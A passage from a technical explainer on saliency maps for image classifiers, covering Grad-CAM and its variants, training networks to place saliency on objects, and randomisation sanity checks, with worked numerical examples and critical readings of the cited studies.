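In the 2 by 2 example, this gives 1 at the top left and −0.33 and −0.67 in the bottom row. The class activation map has 1.5, −0.2 and −0.4 in the same cells. Both maps are highest at the top left, but only the class activation map preserves the balance between the evidence for the class (1.5 in total) and against it (0.6).

### Coarse cells, wide windows

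A Grad-CAM map of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 values, one for each 16 by 16 pixel square of the image. Any finer detail in the heatmap comes from interpolation. Enlarging the 2 by 2 map to 4 by 4 pixels with the usual bilinear method gives a top row of 1.5, 1.125, 0.375 and 0. The top left cell covers only four of the sixteen pixels, but nine have positive values, so the heatmap colors parts of three cells whose value was zero. Selvaraju and colleagues note that thin objects such as bicycles can vanish at this resolution, and that a map that highlights the cat can't show why the network called it a tiger cat.

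The coarse grid also hides how much of the image can affect each unit. A unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 takes its input, through the earlier filters and pooling layers, from a window of 196 by 196 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Pixels near the middle of the window usually matter more because more paths connect them to the unit, but the heatmap shows the unit's response in its own small square whichever pixels caused it. Some of the value of a bright cell on a dog's head could therefore come from the grass. Even the exact accounting of class activation mapping applies to cells in the last layer, not to the pixels underneath them.

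Covering patches of the image and measuring how far the score falls gives a rough check of a map's faithfulness. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the resulting occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive Excitation Backprop and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. The ordering supports this, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak, so many Grad-CAM maps could still mark the wrong patches.

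### What averaging the gradient loses

Away from pooled networks, the slope can vary from cell to cell, and the average may then have the wrong sign at the very cell where a feature is active. Suppose the network in the example has no pooling, and one fully connected layer without a constant term reads all eight feature-map values. The slopes are then simply its weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix} \text{ for the first map,} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}-1&-0.8\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix} \text{ for the second}$$

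The gradients average to 0.5 and −0.2, so Grad-CAM again marks only the top left cell, which is the only cell that lowered the class score. It leaves out both cells in the bottom row, which raised the score. The top left cell contributed −0.6 and the bottom row contributed 0.4 and 1.2, which add up to a total score of 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose skipping the average. HiResCAM multiplies each feature-map value by its own slope and then adds up the maps:

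$$\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

This is gradient times input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In the example it gives −0.6, 0, 0.4 and 1.2, which are the actual contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that it gives the actual contributions for every convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer.

Draelos and Carin tested both methods on two such networks, using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The distance between the HiResCAM map and the true contributions was zero, as the proof guarantees, while Grad-CAM's distance was above zero for every class. Although less faithful, Grad-CAM's maps matched outlines of the objects better on both networks, with an intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1% on one and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. Crowd workers who saw 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's to be more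 focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread the highlight over more of the object than the network used.

Their objection is narrower than the title suggests, and matters most for networks without global average pooling and for maps read from earlier layers. ResNet, GoogleNet and DenseNet all end in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last layer. The researchers had to remove the pooling from their two test networks to see a difference. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the two maps differ, but the guarantee for HiResCAM no longer holds.

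### Guided Grad-CAM

To get fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it pixel by pixel by the map from guided backpropagation. For an image of a cat and a dog, the product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes when the class is "tiger cat" and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues take the stripes to be important for recognising this kind of cat.

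Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, and the result gives evidence about which region matters for a class, but not which details within it. Grad-CAM barely varies across a stripe a few pixels wide, so every fine line comes from guided backpropagation, which produces nearly the same picture for every class. The lines therefore show whatever the photograph contains in that region. This matters for Selvaraju and colleagues' study of whether maps help people decide which network to trust, because the study used these sharper pictures.

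### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to look for bias in training data. They retrained an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out images from the same search engine, but its accuracy on a separate test set was only 82%.

The maps fell on faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then counted the training images and found men in 78% of the pictures of doctors and women in 93% of the pictures of nurses. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%, and in their examples the new maps fell on the white coat and stethoscope of a doctor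 and the short sleeves of a nurse.

This is a good example of a map that is useful even though it doesn't show what a person would want to see. But the map only suggested where to look. A coarse heatmap that highlights the face can't show whether the model used gender, hair length or the angle of the head. The evidence for gender comes from the errors and the counts, which someone could have collected without a map. Rebalancing the data would probably have raised accuracy on a balanced test whether or not the first maps were faithful, so the eight-point gain is weak evidence that they were.

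### Which variant repairs what

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues review the many later variants, most of which fix only one defect. Grad-CAM++ refines the average with higher-order derivatives so that several objects of the same class can all appear. HiResCAM and LayerCAM keep a separate weight for every cell, and LayerCAM uses these weights to make maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids and units that respond to smaller regions of the image. Score-CAM avoids gradients, which can be noisy or saturate, by masking the image with each feature map in turn and using the change in the class score as the weight. It needs one run of the network per feature map and was about eight times slower in the review's tests. Eigen-CAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps, which is the same for every class. *CAMERAS* combines maps from copies of the image at several sizes, and warns that sharpening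 a map with built-in assumptions can make it depend less on the network.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method, SVD-Fusion CAM, addresses both the averaging and the coarse grid. They show that averaging amounts to assuming that each feature map's gradient is constant across the image. Their method instead puts all the gradients in one table, with a row per cell and a column per feature map. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table into simple patterns, to find the spatial patterns that account for most of the table. They prove that the strongest pattern approximates the gradient at least as well as the constant one. The method then combines a coarse layer with a finer one. On the brain scans, the full method raised pointing accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, but combining layers with a single weight per feature map lowered it by 1.8 points, so a finer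 grid helps little if the weights are still averages.

HiResCAM keeps the entire gradient and so has no approximation error, but at the same layer it concentrated less on the tumours than the new method did, with a lift of 2.02 against 2.19. Grad-CAM's lift was 1.65. The strongest pattern holds only 30 to 35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values), and the first five together hold 63 to 69%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the rest makes the map more concentrated but less faithful to the gradient.

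### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM can also be applied to vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 pixels wide in the common ViT-B/16, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then update each token with information from all the others. To compute Grad-CAM, a program arranges the tokens in the same grid as their patches, so that the values at each position in the list form one feature map. In the standard design, the class score is computed from one extra token that doesn't represent a patch. The patch tokens that leave the last attention layer don't affect the score, so their gradient is zero and the feature maps have to be taken from earlier in the network.

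For an image 224 pixels wide, the grid is 14 by 14, the same as VGG-16's. The reach problem is worse, because a token can hold information from anywhere in the image after a single attention layer. Methods designed for transformers often use the attention weights instead. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) object in *Learn to Rank* that these methods can leave out parts of the network other than attention. Other methods remove patches and measure how the output changes. This measures effects directly, but it is slow, and the maps are blocky because whole patches are removed.

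Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network to produce a map with a value for every pixel in one pass. It learns to rank regions so that the classifier's probability falls quickly as they are removed and rises quickly as they are restored. The resulting maps follow object outlines closely, even for transformers. But the second network could simply learn where objects usually end and outline them in every image, regardless of what the classifier used. An optional step reduces this risk somewhat by adjusting the map for a particular image with a few gradient passes through the classifier.

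## Training a classifier so that its saliency peaks fall on the object

The methods and tests described so far leave the trained network unchanged. In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020) instead train a classifier to produce better saliency maps. As in the pointing game, they define the better map as the one whose peak lies on the annotated object. They expected a network that relies on the object to cope better with new kinds of image. For example, if the training photographs show soccer balls mostly on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a drawing of a ball on white paper.

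### The training rule

The network is a ResNet-50, and training lasts 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. Most epochs are ordinary training. In every fifth epoch, the program takes these steps for each image:

1. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the true class at the last convolutional block.
2. It checks whether the map's peak lies on the annotated object, whose outline it has shrunk to the same grid.
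3. If the peak is on the object, it makes a mask that keeps every cell where the map is above zero. Otherwise it uses the annotation as the mask.
4. It multiplies the block's feature maps by the mask, completes the classification and updates the weights as usual.

With $s$ for the saliency map, $g$ for the annotation (1 on the object and 0 elsewhere) and $A^k$ for the feature maps, the rule is

$$m = \begin{cases}\mathbb{1}(s > 0) & \text{if } g = 1 \text{ at the peak of } s\\ g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad A^k \leftarrow m \odot A^k$$

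The 2 by 2 grid from the previous section shows what the mask does. In a network that ends in global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, the cells contribute 1.5 and 0 in the top row and −0.2 and −0.4 in the bottom row, for a class score of 0.9. If the object is in the top left cell, the peak is on it, and the mask removes the bottom row. The score rises to 1.5, so the image becomes easier to classify and the network probably learns little from it. If the object fills the bottom row, the mask keeps only that row, and the score drops to −0.6. The network must now learn to find evidence for the class in cells that used to lower its score. The network therefore changes mostly in response to images where the peak misses the object.

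Under this rule, the network can still use context in two ways. First, when the peak is on the object, the mask also keeps any context with positive values in the map. Second, each cell in the last block takes its input from a wide window of the image, so a cell on a skateboard can carry information about the street.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

Zunino and colleagues trained on about 25,000 COCO photographs of ten classes, such as airplane, knife and skateboard. On about 16,000 validation photographs, accuracy was 61.87% with standard training and 62.04% with guided training. The difference is too small to count as a gain, but guidance did not reduce accuracy here.

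The guided network's map was better localised on 1,321 of the validation photographs. Bargal and Zunino later described the improvement as a 25% increase in the number of correctly classified images with a well-placed peak. The result mainly confirms that the training worked on new photographs, since peak placement is what the rule trains for.

The results on six kinds of image absent from the training data are more informative, because they don't depend on a saliency map. The six kinds were computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. The guided network's accuracy ranged from 14.49% on quick drawings to 84.98% on paintings. Its relative gain averaged 2.56% over the six, which is roughly 1.3 percentage points given its mean accuracy of about 51%.

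That gain is modest compared with the effect of the settings. Applying the mask after the third block instead of the fourth lowered the mean by 0.9 points, and applying it every tenth epoch instead of every fifth lowered it by 0.7. The researchers compared these settings on the same six kinds of image, so choosing the best one may have slightly inflated the result. However, they saw a similar trend when they trained on about 11,000 PASCAL VOC photographs, and the guidance still helped when they combined it with random changes to colour and sharpness.

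### What the crowd workers preferred

Zunino and colleagues also tested whether people share their definition of a better explanation. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. They showed each worker a photograph with two Grad-CAM maps, one from each network, in random order, and asked which "highlight" better explained the presence of the named object, such as an airplane. The instructions gave no examples of a good answer.

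Ten workers judged each of the 1,321 images, for a total of 13,210 votes from 190 people. A batch of ten images took them 137 seconds on average and paid $0.10. The guided network's map won on 887 images, which is 67% of all the images and about 80% of those with a winner. The standard network's map won on 209, and the vote was tied on 225.

The researchers used only the 1,321 photographs on which the guided network had already scored better on the automatic metric, so the study measures how often people agree with the metric in those cases. It doesn't cover the rest of the validation set, which is more than nine tenths of the photographs. Even on the selected images, the workers did not favour the guided network a third of the time.

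The question also made this a test of plausibility. A worker asked for evidence that an airplane is present can answer by finding the airplane, without knowing how either network reached its decision. Workers would probably not choose a map that correctly showed a network relying on the sky.

Finally, the same saliency method produced both maps, but for different networks. Suppose the standard network recognises skateboards by the street and the guided network recognises them by the board. Both maps could then be entirely faithful, and a vote for the guided network's map would express a preference for how that network classifies images. This preference may be sensible, but it isn't evidence that the map explains its network better. The study therefore can't support a ranking of saliency methods, and it supports a ranking of the two networks only if their maps are faithful.

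### Evidence that resembles earlier evidence

Several of the same researchers had already tried defining good evidence without annotation. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) counts the evidence for a prediction as reasonable if it resembles the evidence behind earlier correct predictions of the same class. The method uses this test to correct a classifier's answers on closely related classes, such as bird species, where the right answer is often among the top few guesses. On a set of 120 dog breeds, the first guess was right 86.9% of the time, and one of the first five was right 98.9% of the time.

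The first step is to build a collection of evidence from correctly classified training images. For each image, a program computes a contrastive Excitation Backprop map for the correct class and cuts out a patch of 150 by 150 pixels around the peak. It then blacks out a smaller square around the peak and repeats the process up to two more times to find the next most salient parts. It keeps each additional patch only if the network still classifies the image correctly with the earlier squares blacked out. A second network, the Evidence CNN, learns to predict the class from the patches alone.

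For a new image, the program takes the original network's three or five most probable classes and cuts out three patches for each. The Evidence CNN then gives the probability of that class for each patch. The final value for class $c$ is

$$T_c = 0.4\,P_c + 0.3\,E_{c,0} + 0.2\,E_{c,1} + 0.1\,E_{c,2}$$

where $P_c$ is the original probability and $E_{c,0}$ to $E_{c,2}$ are the probabilities from the patches, starting with the most salient. Suppose the original network gives 0.5 to "yellow-throated vireo" and 0.4 to "yellow-breasted chat", but the Evidence CNN gives 0.3 for each vireo patch and 0.7 for each chat patch. The totals are 0.38 and 0.58, so the answer changes to the chat.

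With a ResNet-101 as the original network, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.4% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.5% on dogs and from 87.5% to 89.1% on aircraft. A stronger network that already used several parts of the image also improved, from 86.5% to 87.7% on birds. Bargal and Zunino report that random patches gave about the same accuracy as the original images alone, so the gains depend on where the patches come from, not just on having a second network.

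This is good evidence that the peaks fall on parts that help tell the classes apart. It is weaker evidence that the original network relied on those parts, because the Evidence CNN learns from the patches independently. Under the definition, a consistent shortcut also counts as reasonable evidence. If a network correctly labelled many training pictures as "hummingbird" because of a bird feeder, a patch showing a feeder would qualify. The annotation rule would exclude that patch, but it would also exclude useful context.

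Other training methods also work without annotations. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) masks the input features with the smallest gradients and trains the network to give nearly the same output without them. Schmidt's *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) uses class activation maps to make a network rely on more diverse features, and reports strong results on unfamiliar kinds of image. A network may therefore generalise better because it uses more kinds of evidence, whether or not its saliency peak moves onto the object.

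### When ignoring context helps

Context improves predictions as long as its relation to the class stays the same. A classifier that uses grass to recognise soccer balls loses useful evidence if it must ignore the grass, which matters unless the ball is easy to recognise by itself. Zunino and colleagues therefore apply their mask in only some epochs. They expected masking in every iteration to discard context completely and lower accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but they give no figures for this.

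Chest X-rays provide a clearer comparison. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospitals. In one version, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital, and the test set reversed this link. In the other, the hospital was unrelated to the disease. They did the same for pneumonia, using the direction from which the X-ray was taken instead of the hospital.

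"Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization" compared standard training with several methods that use a marked region. The region was a set of annotated boxes for the pneumonia task and a circle that left out the edges of the image for the heart task. One method shuffled the pixels outside the region. ActDiff trained the network on the full image but penalised differences between its internal responses to the full and shuffled versions. GradMask penalised gradients outside the region.

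The first number in each cell below is the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The second number is the intersection over union between the gradient map and the region.

| Training | Heart, link reversed | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, link reversed | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.48 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.76 / 0.17 |
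| Shuffled outside | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.68 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.13 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.75 / 0.16 |

All three methods helped when the link was reversed. Without a link, shuffling and ActDiff lowered accuracy, and the drop for pneumonia was large. Lost context may be only part of the cause, since the network trained on shuffled images had never seen a complete X-ray before the test.

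Better maps didn't reliably accompany better predictions. For the heart, shuffling gave the highest AUC under the reversed link without improving the overlap. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly, and GradMask had the best overlap but predicted no better than chance. Maps and accuracy did improve together in an artificial task where the misleading cue always appeared in the same place, away from the object. Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose a network that has learned the wrong cue. Their samples were small and the shifts extreme, and they call for tests in other settings before generalizing.

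### Changing the network or only its map

A network trained to produce object-centred maps might learn to rely on objects, or it might learn to produce the maps while classifying images in much the same way as before. The "cat" and "dog" network from the section on gradients shows that the second outcome is possible. Adding the same term to both class scores removed the context pixel from the map without changing any prediction. A training penalty on saliency outside the box would fall to zero after this change.

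In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested for this kind of failure. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut to the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. For the main test, they assigned shortcuts at random, so a network that relied on them would do badly.

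They compared ways of using the object's outline in training, including these three additions to the usual classification error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{object only}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_g),\, y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{outside}} = \big\lVert s \odot (1 - g)\big\rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = 1 - \cos(s, g)$$

The object-only term is the classification error on $x_g$, a copy of the image in which a uniform background replaces everything but the object. The other two terms use the gradient map $s$, scaled so that its values add up to 1. One penalises saliency outside the object, and the other rewards similarity between the map and the object's outline.

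Training on object-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The terms that act on the saliency map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 points. These accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each term based on accuracy on the test with random shortcuts.

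Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut, which requires no saliency map. Object-only training shifted the networks towards the object most reliably, especially when the shortcut was the corner square or a background that strongly predicted the class. It was less effective against the colour cast, which also covers the object and so remains when the background is removed. They compare the result for the map-based terms to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it.

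Zunino and colleagues' rule is closer to object-only training because it removes evidence before the network classifies the image and never rewards the map itself. This and the gain on unfamiliar images make it likely that the guided network came to rely somewhat less on context. The larger number of well-placed peaks adds little evidence for this, and the researchers didn't test the network on objects or backgrounds alone.

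Recent methods often train the saliency map directly. *Learning to Look* (2025) trains class activation maps to match regions marked by a vision-language model, which avoids manual annotation. In *CAMAL* (2026), Hundal, Dong and colleagues consider such regions too inaccurate and use segmentation masks, which follow the object's outline. Their loss term is the average Grad-CAM value outside the object minus the average inside it, so it rewards a map for covering the object as well as for avoiding the background.

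The maps changed greatly. For a vision transformer trained on flowers, their intersection over union with the object was 80.7%, compared with 10.1% for a version guided by machine-marked regions. But the version with the better-aligned maps was slightly less accurate, at 92.5% against 94.2%. Over 18 combinations of network and dataset, the two approaches were about equally accurate. Both often beat standard training, so guidance may help for reasons other than where the map falls. Hundal and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as modest, though their maps also did better in tests that removed the highlighted pixels and measured the loss of confidence.

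Two other results fit this pattern. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports maps focused on the regions experts had marked, with accuracy about the same as before. The network may have found equally good evidence in those regions, or only the map may have moved. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trains a vision transformer on records of where people looked. Its maps moved closer to human gaze than those of a control network trained on the same records assigned to the wrong images, so pairing the records with the right images mattered. The control doesn't show whether the network's decisions came to depend on the places people looked.

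The choice of saliency method can also affect accuracy. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), guiding training with SmoothGrad instead of Grad-CAM raised accuracy on one unfamiliar collection of photographs from 39.04% to 44.50%.

### Saliency as a reward

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write out their reasoning before answering. For each image patch, the saliency map adds up its contributions, through the written reasoning, to the scores of the answer's words. Each answer is rewarded for being correct, for following the required format, and for its map's score in the energy-based pointing game, where the box surrounds the part of the image needed to answer the question. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes those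 with above-average rewards more likely.

On held-out questions, the peak fell inside the box in 38.63% of cases, up from 24.49% for the original model with 7 billion parameters. The same kind of training without the saliency reward reached 32.58%, so more than half of the improvement came from learning to reason and answer. Across nine benchmarks, the full method scored 1.5% higher than training without the saliency reward. A model trained with the saliency reward alone came within 0.6% of the full method, although this reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. This suggests that the training changed more than the maps.

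Gong and colleagues call an answer more faithful when its map agrees better with the box, but this agreement measures plausibility. They tested the faithfulness of their saliency method separately, by removing and restoring highlighted pixels, and it did as well as or better than most alternatives. However, they report this test for an original model with 3 billion parameters, before any saliency training. Dembinsky and colleagues found that guided training can make maps less faithful. In one case, accuracy, reliance on the object and the position of the saliency all improved, but the maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the network's answer. A test on the original model therefore can't show that the maps are still faithful after training.

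## The randomisation tests: does the map depend on what the network learned?

Unlike pointing scores, randomisation tests don't need boxes drawn by people. The tester replaces what the network has learned with something random and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't show anything the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because they suspected that researchers were choosing saliency methods by how good the maps looked.

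### Scrambling the weights

The first test begins with a trained network and a saliency map for one image. The tester gives the top layer new random weights, like those of a network before training, and makes a new map. The tester then does the same to each layer below in turn, until no learned weights remain. In a second version, the tester randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained, to see which layers the map depends on.

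Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also used small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. They compared each new map with the original using three measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation puts the pixels of each map in order of value and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated maps. The researchers computed it with the signs of the values and again without them.
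- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
- The third measure counts the directions of edges in each part of a map and correlates the counts.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as soon as the top layer's weights were randomised, while the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. In the first version of their paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation didn't respond to randomisation at all, but they later corrected this on the page that hosts their code. Its map hardly depends on the upper layers, but becomes distorted once the lower ones are random. Even with every layer randomised, the map still looks a lot like the photograph, as we would expect from Nie and colleagues' theorem on image recovery.

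For a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation also produced almost the same picture with completely random weights as with trained ones. A radiologist could easily find that picture convincing because it shows the bones.

The result for Guided Grad-CAM is harder to trust. This map is the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, so a change in Grad-CAM should at least move the bright region. One reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to those from guided backpropagation, even in corners where Grad-CAM was zero. If the published maps have the same fault, they provide no separate evidence about Guided Grad-CAM.

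Grad-CAM's good result also depends on the similarity measure used. Its maps for Inception v3 after randomisation were about as close to the originals, measured by structural similarity, as those of the two guided methods. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them look alike within a small window.

In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they were included. The three-pixel network shows how this can happen. Suppose the new random weights reverse the roles of its two hidden units, so that $S = h_2 - h_1$. Gradient times input changes from $(4, 0, -3)$ to $(-4, 0, 3)$. Without signs, the two maps are identical and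 their rank correlation is 1. With signs, it is −1, because the pixel that counted most for "cat" now counts most against it.

According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly replied to the paper that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs. That seems the fairer comparison for a method whose signs have a meaning. But someone who views the map as an ordinary heatmap of absolute values would still see the same bird for a trained network and a partly random one.

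### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 may carry the label 2, and trains a new network on them. Since the labels no longer match what the pictures show, the network has to memorise the label of each picture. Adebayo and colleagues trained such a network until its accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

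The results on MNIST and Fashion MNIST were similar to those of the first test. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected pieces. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many values changed sign, but the shape of the digit stayed clear. The researchers thought an analyst might well accept such a map as an explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

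This test is less clear-cut than the first. Another reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objected that the features that help a network memorise an image may be the same ones that help classify it. To memorise a picture of a 7, a network has to use the strokes, because the rest of the picture is black. A method that marks the strokes for both networks could be right both times.

### Why the picture survives

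An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, so changing a network's weights doesn't affect the detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with several saliency maps of the same photographs, and the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked strikingly similar to it. People tend to accept such outlines as an explanation because objects have edges and the viewer already knows which object the class name refers to.

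The researchers also show that a convolutional layer can produce edges without any training. Take a network with one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights, followed by a ReLU, whose output is the sum of all the responses. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{u} a_u\,w_{up}$$

where the sum runs over the nine units $u$ whose window contains the pixel $p$. The factor $a_u$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, and $w_{up}$ is the filter weight that the unit applies to that pixel. In an even area of the image, all the units around a pixel are in the same state, so the gradient has the same value throughout the area. At an edge, some units are on and others off, and the gradient changes.

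A single row of pixels shows this. Let the brightness be $(1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3)$, and let each unit compute twice the pixel on its right minus three times the pixel on its left. Where the brightness is constant, the result is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. Only the two units at the step are active, so the gradient is $(0, -3, -3, 2, 2, 0)$ and the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

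It is debatable whether that is a fault of the map. The reviewer who objected to the label test pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is more or less an edge detector, so a map that shows edges may describe it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues accept a related point, that a map that ignores the weights may still contain some information about the network's architecture. They would use such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

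Multiplying a map by the input also keeps the picture visible, simply because the product contains the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs, pixel by pixel, by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the two products of each photograph still resembled each other. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where the black background pixels are zero and stay zero after multiplication.

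Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by $x - x'$, the difference between the image and the baseline. Without this multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step of the randomisation onwards, and their structural similarity to the original was almost half that of the multiplied maps. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero at the first step for both versions.

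They recommend that users look at the map both with and without the factor. But the version without it shows average slopes, which no longer add up to the change in the score, so leaving out the factor removes the picture but also loses completeness. On text, where the program adds up the values for each word, both versions responded to the randomisation. The trouble with the multiplied map therefore comes largely from how it looks when the input is an image.

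### What follows from a pass or a fail

A map that stays the same when the weights change can't help with a task that depends on the weights, such as finding out why the network made a mistake. This conclusion doesn't require anyone to know the correct map or judge what counts as good evidence, so the tests meet Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for a test of faithfulness.

Passing the tests is much weaker evidence about a method than failing them. A program that ignores the image and fills the map with random numbers computed from the weights would pass both tests, since any change in the weights would give a new map. Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as checks to perform before using a method. The reviewer who questioned the Guided Grad-CAM maps wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones.

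Later papers sometimes conclude more than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new vision transformer, finds that the model's maps change a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps could still mark the wrong regions.

### Does the task decide the result?

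Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that even failing a randomisation test may be weak evidence against a saliency method. An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background. The correct map for a trained network marks the digit, but an untrained network also responds mainly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The pictures therefore make the two maps similar. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet, with its single, centred objects, has the same effect.

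In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, something that influences both the trained network and the images used in the test. Their remedy is to compare maps over several tasks that could have included the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. If $S(x; M_t)$ and $S(x; M')$ differ clearly on any task, the method is sensitive to the network.

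Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network should use different parts of the picture from an untrained one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the pictures, and the network had to classify each picture as complete or incomplete. In another, some pictures contained a digit along with a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy. The third task paired two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. An 18-layer ResNet reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

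Guided backpropagation passed in all of these cases. Its map for the trained network covered only the espresso, while its maps for an untrained network and for one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures covered both halves. The plain gradient behaved the same way. The evidence is a set of example maps without a similarity score, but the difference is clear enough to rule out the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network learned.

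This doesn't make guided backpropagation safe for explaining a class. The maps for the espresso pairs were all for the correct label. A network that has learned to ignore baboons may do so in its lower layers, which guided backpropagation does respond to. The method's map for "banana" might also show the espresso. Sixt and Landgraf found this with another method, whose map changed with the class it was asked to explain but not with the network's output.

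Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully performed randomisation test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried passed it. They don't dispute that a map should depend on the network.

### What remains after the upper layers are random

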